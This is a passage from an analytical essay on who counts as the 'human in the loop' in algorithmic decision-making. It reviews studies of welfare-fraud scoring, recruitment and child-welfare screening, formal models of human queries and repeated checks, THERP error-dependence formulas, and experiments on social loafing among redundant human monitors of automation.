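In the benefits office, who counts as "the human in the loop" depends on the definition. A machine-learning researcher might name the annotators. Under Crootof and colleagues' definition, the caseworker and the supervisor are both in the loop. Under Baum and Laux's gate test, the same two people are in the loop for the process of suspending payments, but nobody is for the process of flagging claims.

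A stricter definition would settle which job title gets the label, but the decisions would still depend on one another. Take an honest claimant whose score lay just under the original threshold. She loses her benefit because the manager lowered the threshold, the caseworker misread her file in seventeen minutes and the supervisor signed. Had any of the three acted differently, she would have been paid. The word "the" implies that one of them was the human safeguard and the others were something else. (Who should answer for her suspension is a further question, since a person can contribute to an outcome without deserving blame for it.)

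### Strategic and practical decision-makers

In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) name two decision-makers in a nested decision. The strategic decision-maker chooses the system and the goals it should serve. The practical decision-maker decides individual cases after receiving the algorithm's recommendation. They count both as humans in the loop.

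One example is a public employment service. An algorithm predicts each job seeker's chance of finding work and recommends, say, whether to pay for a training course. A caseworker, the practical decision-maker, makes the final choice. The strategic decision-makers, perhaps politicians, introduced the system to reduce unemployment. One person can hold both roles, but the practical role usually belongs to many caseworkers in different regions.

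The strategic decision-maker picks the algorithm A that maximises

F(A) = g(A) + Σ wₘ · ρₘ(A)

Here g is the main objective, such as accurate predictions. Each ρₘ is a statistic about society that she cares about, such as the change in unemployment among women, and wₘ is the weight she gives it. But F(A) describes what the algorithm recommends, while caseworkers decide what job seekers get. Tschiatschek and colleagues make two observations about this gap.

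The first is that if nothing constrains the practical decision-makers, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the result. They call this straightforward, and it is, because caseworkers who may overrule every recommendation can follow any policy they like.

Their other observation is that even when caseworkers may change only a small fraction ε of the recommendations, a strategic decision-maker who ignores the caseworkers can choose the wrong algorithm. The proof constructs a case of this kind. In an illustrative example, algorithm A is right 90% of the time and algorithm B 88%, and caseworkers may change 5% of the recommendations. They can spot B's errors in an interview but not A's, so with their help B reaches 93% while A stays at 90%. A minister who compared the algorithms without the caseworkers would therefore buy the worse one. The proof establishes that such cases exist but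 not that they are common.

As one remedy, Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing the algorithm that performs best under the most harmful changes the caseworkers could make. This cautious rule would not necessarily have helped the minister. If her caseworkers changed 5% of the recommendations, and every change turned a right answer into a wrong one, A would fall to 85% and B to 83%, so the rule would still select A. To choose well, she needs to know how her caseworkers actually change the recommendations.

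The caseworkers lack information too. Even a caseworker who could perfectly predict who would find a job wouldn't know whether to favour the people with the best prospects or a group the politicians particularly wanted to encourage.

#### The simulation

Tschiatschek and colleagues then tried to show the size of the effect. They used 506 records from a Boston housing dataset, each with 13 features, and trained a model to predict whether house values were above or below the median. Two of the features, which the dataset labels "proportion of blacks" and "property tax rate", were not supposed to influence the predictions. Training penalized the model if the records it put in the upper half differed from the average on either feature. The penalties had weights of 0.5 and 0.25, which represented the strategic decision-maker's values.

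In one test, researchers looked for other weights that would have changed at most 1% of decisions, and found a wide range. A practical decision-maker who changes one decision in a hundred could therefore make the outcome fit quite different priorities. In another test, the researchers corrected randomly chosen recommendations to match the true answer, as an expert might, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The fairness statistics got worse as they corrected more recommendations, which they attributed to bias in the data.

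The last test had several practical decision-makers. The researchers split the records into two groups by the racial variable, as if each group were one caseworker's district, and compared three strategies on records the model had not seen in training. A larger penalty is worse, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Strategy | What the simulated decision-makers do | Penalty, racial variable | Penalty, tax rate | Accuracy |
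|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpt | Pursue the strategic goals across the whole population | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| LocalCorrectGT | Correct some decisions in each group to match the true answer | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| LocalOptSociety | Pursue the strategic goals within each group separately | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

Tschiatschek and colleagues conclude that GlobalOpt gives the best trade-off and that decision-makers in practice need to coordinate. The general argument for coordination is sound, because no caseworker can use her own files alone to pursue a goal defined by a national figure, such as the gap between two regions.

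The numbers are much weaker support. LocalOptSociety had a lower penalty than GlobalOpt on the racial variable and was slightly more accurate. It did worse only on the tax rate. With the weights from the earlier tests, its total penalty is 3.94 against 4.18 for GlobalOpt, so by this measure the uncoordinated caseworkers did better. The differences are also small relative to the standard errors. Because the researchers split the house values at the median, someone who gave the same answer every time would be right about half the time. Accuracies of 0.45 to 0.55 are no better than that, so it's hard to read the table as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

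The "decision-makers" in the simulation were rules applied to a spreadsheet, not human subjects. The dataset is contested because it treats the racial make-up of a town as a predictor of house prices. Tschiatschek and colleagues chose it so that others could easily reproduce the work, and because most public employment datasets contain no information on individuals. Their two observations do not depend on the simulation, which cannot show how far real caseworkers shift the outcome of a policy.

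### Pipelines in practice

Amsterdam built a system close to the one in the invented office. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, one employee used to decide whether a welfare application was worth investigating and whether a colleague with additional powers should assess it. The city developed a model called Smart Check to help with this initial screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the city had trained the model on past investigations. It predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

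More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas the old procedure had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such a mixture can easily flag too many people. In a 2023 pilot, the number of investigations rose, although the city had wanted fewer, and the share that were justified barely changed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. If so, other people's choices about the training cases and the threshold led to extra work for investigators and extra investigations for applicants.

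According to the city's own, more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no employee decisions from the same months to compare it with.

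Where an organisation adds a model to a process can matter as much as how well the model works. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied a municipality that was considering an AI tool for recruitment. In its existing process, a recruiter and a hiring manager each score the applicants, then meet to draw up a shortlist. Tests and interviews follow, and the hiring manager makes the final choice. Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of adding the tool to this process.

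With minimal integration, the tool only collects applications and removes people who lack a mandatory qualification. The recruiter and the manager still score everyone else. With what the study calls assessment integration, the tool also does the scoring, and the people at the meeting discuss its ranking. None of them has scored the candidates, so none arrives with an independent opinion. Accepting the ranking takes no effort, while overriding it means going through each candidate's detailed scores. With full integration, there is no meeting. Candidates above a threshold go on to the tests and the interview, and the tool rejects the rest without anyone seeing them.

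A hiring manager makes the final choice in all three versions, so the municipality could truthfully say that a human decides whom to hire. But the tool can reject people who have every mandatory qualification before anyone at the municipality has considered them only in the last version. The study analysed the process on paper, before the municipality had integrated the tool, so the worry about the meeting is a prediction. The study also found that the tool's supplier has human evaluators score a minority of candidates by hand. The recruiter would not know about these evaluators, and the results don't show which candidates they scored.

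Sometimes nobody can reconstruct an early decision afterwards. *Applied and Filtered (2026)*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, describes seven stages between an employer's vacancy and the final hire. An analyst chooses the keywords the platform uses to search for candidates, and later picks the shortlist. The agency documents neither step, and it has no feedback that would reveal discrimination in the employers' final decisions. If an analyst's keyword excluded most older applicants, the analyst would have no way to find out. *Resume-ing Control (2026)*, an interview study of recruiters, cites earlier researchers who cautioned that real authority often lies in such preliminary stages, where a system frames and filters the data before a practitioner gets involved.

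Experiments can measure how one person's information affects the next person's decisions. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on a recruitment platform. In one, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an interview with an AI system. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the résumé and an automated résumé score, or to one who also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager interviewed everyone shortlisted, without knowing whether their recruiter had seen the report. He passed 46% of the candidates whose recruiters had seen it and 29% of the others, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (standard error 8.5).

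The other experiment made the AI interview part of a live application process with 34,493 applicants. The difference was 20 points, with a standard error of 11.8, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. About three quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it, so the recruiters were also choosing from a different group of people. Both experiments covered junior technical roles, and two of the four authors are affiliated with the company that makes the system. Still, the smaller experiment was well designed. The hiring manager's pass rate rose in it although his information and methods had not changed, so a pass rate is a poor measure of how strict a late reviewer is.

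*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether a later reviewer with more time and better information corrects an earlier one's mistakes. It analyses more than 200,000 reports of child maltreatment in Michigan, in a process with no algorithm at its centre. A screener usually spends about 15 minutes on a call and decides whether to open an investigation. An investigator then has up to 30 days to visit the family and decide whether the child should go into foster care. Because screeners and investigators were both assigned almost at random, the researchers could separate their effects.

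The study compared Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. It measured that potential mainly by whether a new investigation followed within six months. This measure itself depends on someone calling and a screener acting, but the findings also held with other measures. Screeners were 5 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a comparable white child. Investigators saw nearly everything the screeners saw, and more, yet they widened the gap. Among the children they investigated, they placed Black children in foster care at a rate 50% higher than the rate for comparable white children.

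Over the whole process, a call about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care than a call about a white child. The gap was mainly among children at real risk, so it may partly reflect white children who should have been removed and were not. Baron and colleagues attribute 13% to 19% of the gap to the screeners and the rest to the investigators. Correcting only the screeners' decisions would therefore leave more than four fifths of the gap, and the screeners would be unlikely to notice, because they do not systematically learn how their cases end.

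## Formal models of human input and repeated checks

The Michigan investigators had more time and better information than the screeners, but they still did not correct the screeners' mistakes. Whether a later decision repairs an earlier one depends partly on what the later person can change, how the organisation combines the two decisions, and whether the two people tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Formal models exist for each of these factors, and the invented benefits office example includes enough numbers to try them out.

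### The person as an oracle

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve at all. An oracle machine is an ordinary program that can also pause at certain points, write down a question, receive an answer at once from an outside source (the oracle), and continue with that answer. The program contains no instructions for working out the answer.

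In this version of the model, the developer writes the program T and a person supplies the oracle, a function f that turns each question into an answer. Together, T and f make up the whole decision process. The person can be wrong or tired, or can answer at random. The model only requires that the developer cannot predict or control the answers, and so has to design the program to handle any answer.

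Because some questions make no difference to the output, Chiodo and colleagues define a real query as a question at which the process can branch, where the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. For example, benefits software might ask a caseworker whether a claimant has moved house. The query is real if "no" can only lead to continued payment while "yes" can lead to payment or suspension, but not if the program suspends the claim whatever the caseworker answers. The person may also answer any question with an emergency stop, which halts the program without an output and does not count as one of the possible outputs.

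They then distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner for a driver.

In **trivial monitoring**, the program makes no real queries, and the person can only let it run or stop it. For example, a driver enters a start and a destination, a route planner shows one route, and she takes it or ignores it.

In **endpoint action**, the program makes one real query at the end, and the human's answer is the output. For example, a route planner might show the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and one that passes plenty of fuel stations, and the driver picks one.

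In **involved interaction**, the program makes more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, then when she has to be there, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming with her. Each answer can determine the next question. The planner may then suggest the train, or a day closer to her sibling's birthday.

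Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, which turns a problem into a single question and takes the answer as final. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, which allows any number of questions with computation in between. A program that can query the same oracle (here, the human) more times can solve more problems. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction partly for this reason, since an organisation usually has to work with the people it has.

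Oddly, Chiodo and colleagues classify the same veto differently depending on whether the program produces an output after it. Suppose the supervisor in the benefits office can only approve or refuse a suspension. If her refusal halts the program without an output, she is a trivial monitor. If the program records her refusal as "continue payment", there are two possible outputs and she performs an endpoint action. The claimant gets her money either way, and in both cases the supervisor is a gate by Baum and Laux's test, and therefore in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues do call stopping a crucial safety role, so "trivial" describes the computation, not the importance of the veto.

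A real query can also be worthless. A program makes a real query even if it asks "What is 1+1?" and branches on the answer, or if it does the opposite of what the person says. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that it is easy to show that a process contains a person but hard to show that a simpler process, with less for the person to do, would not have produced the same results.

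### Queries and people

Chiodo and colleagues count queries rather than people in their model, and they allow f to stand for several people who answer together or for different people at different points. The formal structure is therefore the same whether one user approves forty steps of an AI agent's work or forty officials approve one step each. A panel of three that reports a single verdict counts as one oracle answering one query.

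Suppose the panel members vote one after another, and two votes out of three are enough to suspend a claim. Under the definition, the first vote is not a real query, because the set of possible outputs is the same whether that vote is yes or no. The second vote is a real query, because it can settle the matter. Yet all three members have equal power, and the order in which they vote is arbitrary. Chiodo and colleagues give a similar example from arithmetic, in which one query is real only because another came before it, and conclude that whether a query is real depends on the whole computation. That is fair, but it means that one can't use real queries to measure how much each person matters.

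Chiodo and colleagues also give little attention to a fixed number of sign-offs in their model. A program that asks a predetermined list of questions could in principle combine them into one large question at the end. Twenty yes-or-no questions would become a single choice among 1,048,576 options. No person could make that choice sensibly, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, but the two processes are nearly the same mathematically. By this reasoning, a caseworker's decision followed by a supervisor's amounts to one question with four possible answers. Chiodo and colleagues deliberately set aside such intermediate cases, which include most offices with two or three reviewers, to study the simplest and most complicated ones.

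Chiodo and colleagues' model also excludes human input during training and development, so the annotators and the data scientist don't appear in it, and the manager's threshold is part of the program. The mathematics also omits limits on attention and time, which Chiodo and colleagues cover separately in a list of ways such arrangements fail.

### Whether explanation has to cost responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues argue that real queries make a process easier to explain. To ask a person a question, the program has to express something about its current state in terms the person understands. Many queries split what would otherwise be one large black box into a chain of smaller ones, with readable exchanges between them. How much this explains depends on the questions. If a planner asks about the departure time, for example, the person learns that the time matters, but not how the planner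 weighs it against fuel.

They argue that the same chain makes responsibility harder to assign. When a person makes one decision at the end, an investigator can see who made it and what effect it had, but after dozens of exchanges it is hard to tell which answer or stretch of computation led to the harm. They call this an "unavoidable explainability–responsibility trade-off" and think that recording the answers does not remove it.

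Recording alone may not be enough, but an investigator who can also replay the process is in a better position. Suppose the benefits software asks the caseworker three questions about each flagged claim: whether the claimant has an undeclared bank account, whether she has moved without telling the office, and whether her medical letter is out of date. The software suspends payment if at least two answers are yes. The office keeps every answer and the exact version of the program.

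In one case the caseworker answered yes, yes and no, and the claimant lost her benefit. The investigator runs the program again with the answer about the bank account changed to no, and the payment continues. Changing the answer about the move has the same effect, but changing the answer about the medical letter does not change the result. There are only eight possible sets of answers, so the investigator can run all of them and see how the answers together determine the result.

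This process is more open than one in which the caseworker sees only a final score, yet the effect of each answer is easy to trace. The trade-off is therefore avoidable in at least some cases. But replaying the exchange becomes much harder as it gets longer and more flexible, and Chiodo and colleagues have a point about those cases.

One difficulty is that several answers may each have been enough on its own to end the benefit. If the caseworker had answered yes three times, changing any one answer would leave two, and the claimant would still lose her benefit. The investigator would have to try changing combinations of answers, and twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million.

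A worse difficulty arises when the questions depend on earlier answers. If the investigator changes the third answer, the program may ask a question it never asked at the time, so the log contains no reply to it. She can ask the caseworker now, but the caseworker knows how the case ended and may not answer as she would have then. This dependence on earlier answers is the main thing that involved interaction adds. If the program uses randomness, as language models usually do, the office would also have to store the random choices.

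The trade-off therefore looks more like a tendency than a law. Chiodo and colleagues sometimes word it closer to this, as when they write that the effect of recorded inputs "remains potentially unknown".

Even a perfect replay only identifies causes. If the caseworker and the supervisor both had to approve suspending a payment, changing either person's answer would have prevented the suspension. The replay therefore attributes the whole effect to each of them and can't divide it between them. It also can't show whether the caseworker answered carelessly or relied on a wrong database entry, which matters in deciding whether to blame her.

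### One approval or two

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, start from the number of reviewers, which Chiodo and colleagues ignore, and do not discuss the program. They define an architecture by how an organisation arranges its decision-makers, who gathers what information, and who communicates what to whom. Their two extreme cases are the hierarchy, which needs every reviewer's approval, and the polyarchy, which needs only one. If two independent reviewers each approve with probability p, a hierarchy approves with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability 2p − p².

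In the benefits office, approving a suspension means judging the claim fraudulent. The model flags 160 fraudulent and 490 honest claims. Suppose the caseworker and the supervisor would each approve suspending 90% of the fraudulent claims and 20% of the honest ones. If both must approve, the office suspends 160 × 0.9² ≈ 130 fraudulent claims and 490 × 0.2² ≈ 20 honest ones. If either can suspend a claim alone, it suspends 160 × 0.99 ≈ 158 fraudulent claims and 490 × 0.36 ≈ 176 honest ones.

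*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, which require a chosen level of consensus, and weighs the gains from extra evaluation against its cost. The table includes a panel in which two votes out of three suspend a claim. The last column assumes that nobody reads a file once its outcome is certain, so a second reviewer reads only the files that the first has not settled.

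| Rule for suspending a claim | Fraudulent claims suspended | Honest claims suspended | Files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 144 | 98 | 650 |
| Both of two must approve | 130 | 20 | 892 |
| Either of two can approve | 158 | 176 | 1,058 |
| Two of three must approve | 156 | 51 | 1,486 |

The office has two humans in the loop under either rule, but the same two people, with the same skill, suspend almost nine times as many honest claimants under one rule as under the other.

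If the office required one approval instead of two, it would catch about 29 more frauds but wrongly suspend about 157 more honest people, or between five and six for each additional fraud caught. The change would be worthwhile only if the office considered a missed fraud more than five times as bad as a wrongful suspension.

The panel of three does better than a single reviewer on both kinds of claim, but at half an hour per file it needs 743 hours instead of 325. If the office adds no staff time, reviewers have only about 13 minutes for each reading. They would then probably make more mistakes than p = 0.9 and p = 0.2 imply, and the panel could lose its advantage.

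In the formulas, p is also a fixed property of the reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz think that an organisation's architecture influences both the errors its members make and how those errors combine, but the squares account only for how they combine. A caseworker who knows that a supervisor will check the file again might read it less carefully. In this example, with two required approvals, each reviewer's rate of wrongly approving the suspension of honest claimants could rise from 20% to nearly 45% before the pair wrongly suspended as many people as one careful reviewer (0.447² ≈ 0.2).

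That calculation, like all the others so far, depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently.

### Checks that share their mistakes

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents faced this problem early, because they needed the probability that an operator would make an error and a colleague would then fail to notice it. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). If person A makes an error with probability k, and person B is equally accurate and completely independent, the probability that both make the error is k². Swain and Guttmann call complete independence "most unusual". They thought complete dependence, in which B always repeats A's error, was also unusual between two people, though less so.

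They divide the range between these extremes into five levels. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce the equations from the handbook's 1983 edition and show that they are all versions of one formula:

P(second error, given a first error) = a + (1 − a) · k

Here k is the second person's error rate when judging afresh, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. One can read the formula as a mixture in which the second person repeats the first one's error with probability a and otherwise judges afresh. For low dependence, a = 1/20 gives 1/20 + 19k/20, which equals the handbook's (1 + 19k)/20, and the other levels work out in the same way.

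The caseworker wrongly passes on 98 honest claims. If the supervisor would wrongly approve 20% of honest claims on a fresh reading, k is 0.2. The model uses the same weights for successes, so the last column applies them to the 144 fraudulent claims that the caseworker correctly passes on.

| Dependence | Handbook formula | Chance that the supervisor repeats the error | Honest claims suspended, of 98 | Fraudulent claims suspended, of 144 |
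|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.20 | 20 | 130 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.24 | 24 | 130 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.31 | 31 | 132 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.60 | 59 | 137 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 98 | 144 |

A supervisor who judges independently of the caseworker prevents about four fifths of the wrongful suspensions. Under high dependence she prevents two fifths, and if she copies the caseworker she prevents none.

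Dependence between reviewers also makes it less important whether an organisation requires one approval or two, because the choice affects the outcome only when the reviewers disagree. With high dependence, the office would suspend 137 fraudulent and 59 honest claims if both reviewers had to approve, and about 151 fraudulent and 137 honest claims if one approval were enough. With complete dependence, it would suspend 144 fraudulent and 98 honest claims under either rule.

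At k = 0.2, low dependence raises the chance that both reviewers err only slightly above the squared error rate, but the relative increase is much larger when reviewers rarely make mistakes. If k is 0.01, both err in one case in 10,000 under independence, about six under low dependence, and about fifty under high dependence.

### Where dependence comes from

Swain and Guttmann expect dependence to increase when two actions are close in time and space or belong to the same function, and when the people resemble each other in status, training and responsibility. They illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. Someone who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it up again in the same direction is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. If he adds from the bottom the second time, dependence is low but not zero, because he may have written a 3 that looks like an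 8. If he waits a day, his arithmetic is practically independent of the first attempt. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he'll probably misunderstand it again the next day, so the independence of a check depends on the kind of error.

Dependence can also come from something that both checks rely on. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician uses test equipment to calibrate three instruments. If his errors on the instruments are independent, each with probability 0.01, he gets all three wrong one time in a million. But he may also set up the test equipment wrongly, with probability 0.01, and then all three instruments appear to need adjusting. Swain and Guttmann assume that he adjusts the first without suspecting a problem. At the second, he becomes suspicious nine times out of ten and rechecks the equipment. Otherwise, he adjusts the second and third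 as well. The chance of three wrong calibrations is then 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or one in a thousand.

The software's score could have the same effect on the benefits office. If a database error gives an honest claimant a high score and an alarming file, the caseworker and the supervisor may both misjudge her even if they never speak. Suppose that 49 of the 490 honest claims look fraudulent to anyone who reads them, and that each reviewer wrongly approves suspending one in nine of the other 441. Each reviewer then wrongly approves 98 suspensions, as before. If both must approve, the office suspends all 49 of the misleading claims and about 5 others, or 54 instead of 20. This is nearly as bad as high dependence, although neither reviewer has influenced the other. To make the check independent, the office would have to give the supervisor different information as well as keep the two reviewers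 apart.

Swain and Guttmann recognise that dependence can also be negative, for instance between rivals, but they leave this out of the THERP model because they considered the usual atmosphere in a nuclear plant cooperative. A supervisor who enjoyed catching the caseworker's mistakes might suspend fewer than 20 of the 98 honest claimants, and probably fewer of the real frauds too.

For chains of three or more checks, Swain and Guttmann assume that each check depends only on the one immediately before it. If the office added a third reviewer who was highly dependent on the supervisor, the 59 wrongful suspensions would fall to about 35. But if all three relied on the same misleading file, a third reviewer would be more likely to repeat the error once two colleagues had made it, and no number of readings would catch the errors in the 49 claims that mislead every reviewer. Swain and Guttmann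 admit that their simplification is not entirely valid, but argue that the error rates were too uncertain to justify anything finer.

### How good the numbers are

Swain and Guttmann chose the weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 for the intermediate levels to give believable answers for typical tasks in nuclear plants, rather than deriving them from measurements, and they say that much of the handbook rests on their own judgment. For example, they rejected a logarithmic scale because it made joint errors look too rare. For two tasks with error rates of 0.003 each, that scale put the chance of failing both at about 0.00004 under low dependence, whereas the formula in the table gives about 0.00016. They had no set rules for deciding which level applies to a given pair of people. They advised analysts to choose the higher level when unsure between two, and to reconsider whenever the estimated chance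 that both a worker and a checker would fail was very low.

According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising the values once data became available. Their preliminary study estimates the value of *a* from the errors of student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For each pair of actions, they calculated how often participants who failed the first action also failed the second, and compared this rate with a basic error rate of 0.001 taken from another method.

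The eight pairs of actions listed have estimated dependence between 20% and 100%. This fits the paper's conclusion that one fixed level cannot describe the dependence between different actions, but the individual estimates are very weak. One of the two values of 100% comes from a single participant who failed both actions. All eight pairs had at least one participant who failed both, and a pair without any would have scored zero. More importantly for the benefits office, the same participant performed both actions, so the results concern one person's successive errors and not a colleague's check.

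The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed a model for identifying how failure of the first action changes the circumstances of later ones. An analyst applying this approach to the benefits office would look at what the supervisor receives. If the caseworker writes "suspected fraud" on the front of the file, her mistake changes what the supervisor reads first.

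## Experiments with two people checking the same automation

If the caseworker knows that a supervisor will look at every claim after her, she may read less carefully. The dependence formulas leave this out because they treat each person's error rate as fixed and account only for whether the errors fall on the same cases. Psychologists have tested the effect by asking people to check an automated system, telling some that they have a partner, and measuring what they do.

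These experiments can measure two separate results, how much effort each person puts into checking and how many faults the pair finds together. A fault counts as found if either partner notices it. A pair can find more faults than one person even if each partner puts in less effort than they would alone.

### Social loafing

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when several people share responsibility for it. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly or pulled a rope less hard when others joined in. The same happens with attention. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

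*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews the conditions that make loafing more likely. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner performs well, and when their work only duplicates the partner's. A double check by two competent people can easily meet all three conditions. But some people work harder when they have a partner, either to outdo the partner or to make up for a weak one.

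### Side by side in a simulated chemical plant

Most of the relevant experiments come from the Technische Universität Berlin, where researchers simulated the control room of a chemical plant. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, all but one of them students, simultaneously calculate orders for chemicals, operate valves to exchange coolant, and monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, participants had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. Some monitored the system alone. Others met a partner who would monitor the same chambers on the other side of a partition, and the researchers told them that only the pair's joint performance would count.

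People working alone fully checked an average of 112 out of 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes, while people with a partner checked 85 each, which is social loafing. Together, the two partners covered 125 diagnoses, 13 more than one person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

Cymek and colleagues conclude that the second person did not make the system more reliable, but their data do not establish this. The automation never failed during the experiment, so there were no faults to find. There were also so few pairs that the difference could be non-significant even if the second person provided a useful gain. The analysis appears to have counted each pair's score twice, once per partner, which would make the comparison look more precise than it was. The trend over time is more worrying. Pairs were clearly ahead for the first eight minutes, but then people working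 alone began to check more, and most of the advantage disappeared.

Two earlier Berlin experiments, from 2007 and 2013, also found that people with a partner checked less, which raised each person's risk of missing a failure. Neither experiment compared a pair's combined performance with one person's, and people working alone did so well that a pair could have done only slightly better.

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two experiments that included automation failures and varied how participants expected to be evaluated. Some participants worked alone, some had a partner and were told that only the team's performance would count, and some had a partner and expected individual feedback at the end. Partners who did not expect individual feedback checked less and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and as a pair they did no better than one person. Partners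 who expected feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, so as a pair they did better than one person.

Since the feedback was due after the experiment, it could not have taught participants anything about their mistakes during it. Expecting someone to look at the participants' individual results was apparently enough.

A short calculation shows how a loss of 25% can cancel the benefit of a second person. Suppose that someone working alone finds a fraction d of the faults, that each partner in a pair finds only 0.75d, and that the partners' misses are independent. Together they find

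1 − (1 − 0.75d)² = 1.5d − 0.5625d²

Two loafing partners together find more faults than one person working alone only if the share that person would find, d, is below about 0.89. If a person alone would find 95% of the faults, the partners find 71% each and 92% together, slightly fewer than the one person. If a person alone would find only 40%, the partners find 30% each but 51% together. The same amount of loafing is therefore more harmful when one careful person would have found nearly all the faults.

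### One inspector after another

In many workplaces, the second person starts when the first has finished. The check is blinded if the second inspector cannot see the first one's results, and non-blinded if she can. Cymek and Manzey tested both versions in 2022, again in a simulated chemical plant where participants had other tasks to do. According to Cymek's later summary, neither inspector loafed in the blinded version. In the non-blinded version, first inspectors did not loaf, but second inspectors who received the results of a highly reliable partner checked much less, and did not use the time they saved to work harder on their other tasks. In both versions, the pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone.

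Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the other tasks. Participants searched for the letter E among Fs in 320 blurred images made to resemble mammograms. They moved the mouse over an image to sharpen one small area at a time, which let Cymek record how much of each image they had looked at. Only one image in ten contained an E.

In the blinded experiment, with 60 people, she found no loafing. Participants uncovered between 87% and 90% of the image area on average, and search times did not differ significantly. Participants who believed they had a partner found slightly more targets than those working alone, but this difference was not significant either.

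The non-blinded experiment had 57 participants. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, significantly less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent. But loafing means working less hard than one would alone, and the second inspectors' time was not significantly different from the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. The gap between first and second inspectors seems to come at least as much from extra effort by the first, who knew that a colleague would see their marks, as from loafing by the second.

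The table shows these results as shares of the possible checks or targets. The fourth column shows the calculated result for two people with the partners' average rates if their misses were independent.

| Experiment | One person alone | Each partner | Pair, if independent | Pair, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, 36 people (diagnoses checked) | 78% | 59% | 83% | 87% |
| Letter search, blinded (targets found) | 40% | 50% and 46% | 73% | 71% |
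| Letter search, non-blinded, last 80 images (targets found) | 36% | 44% and 34% | 63% | 67% |

The last two columns are close, and differences of a few points mean little in samples this small. So any loss in these experiments came from partners checking less, not from their missing the same things. This is partly a result of the design. The partners in the chemical plant could not see each other's checks. In the letter search, the computers were not connected, and Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors afterwards. The experiments are a good test of whether people make less effort when they believe they have a partner, but they provide little evidence about how far one person's mistake spreads to another.

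In the non-blinded experiment, the marks that second inspectors saw came from a script, which marked every target in the first 240 images and none in the last 80. Real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets. No second inspector saw marks like theirs, and Cymek suggests that a less reliable partner might make the second inspector try harder. She cites an earlier document-checking experiment in which second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one.

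Pairs also raised more false alarms than people working alone, averaging 3.0 against 1.6 in the blinded experiment and 4.3 against 1.6 in the non-blinded one. This is expected if either partner's mark counts. Second inspectors in the non-blinded experiment averaged only 0.4 false alarms, far fewer than first inspectors. In practice, second inspectors might also delete some of their partner's wrong marks, but the script contained none.

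It is unclear why second inspectors loafed in 2022 but not, by the strict definition, in 2024. Cymek mainly suggests that people with several jobs are more inclined to leave one of them to a partner. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), similarly concludes that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. However, the experiments also differed in other ways. In 2022 the first inspector's alert indicated only that something was wrong with a product, so confirming it meant checking every reading, whereas in 2024 a mark showed exactly where to look.

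### A robot as the first inspector

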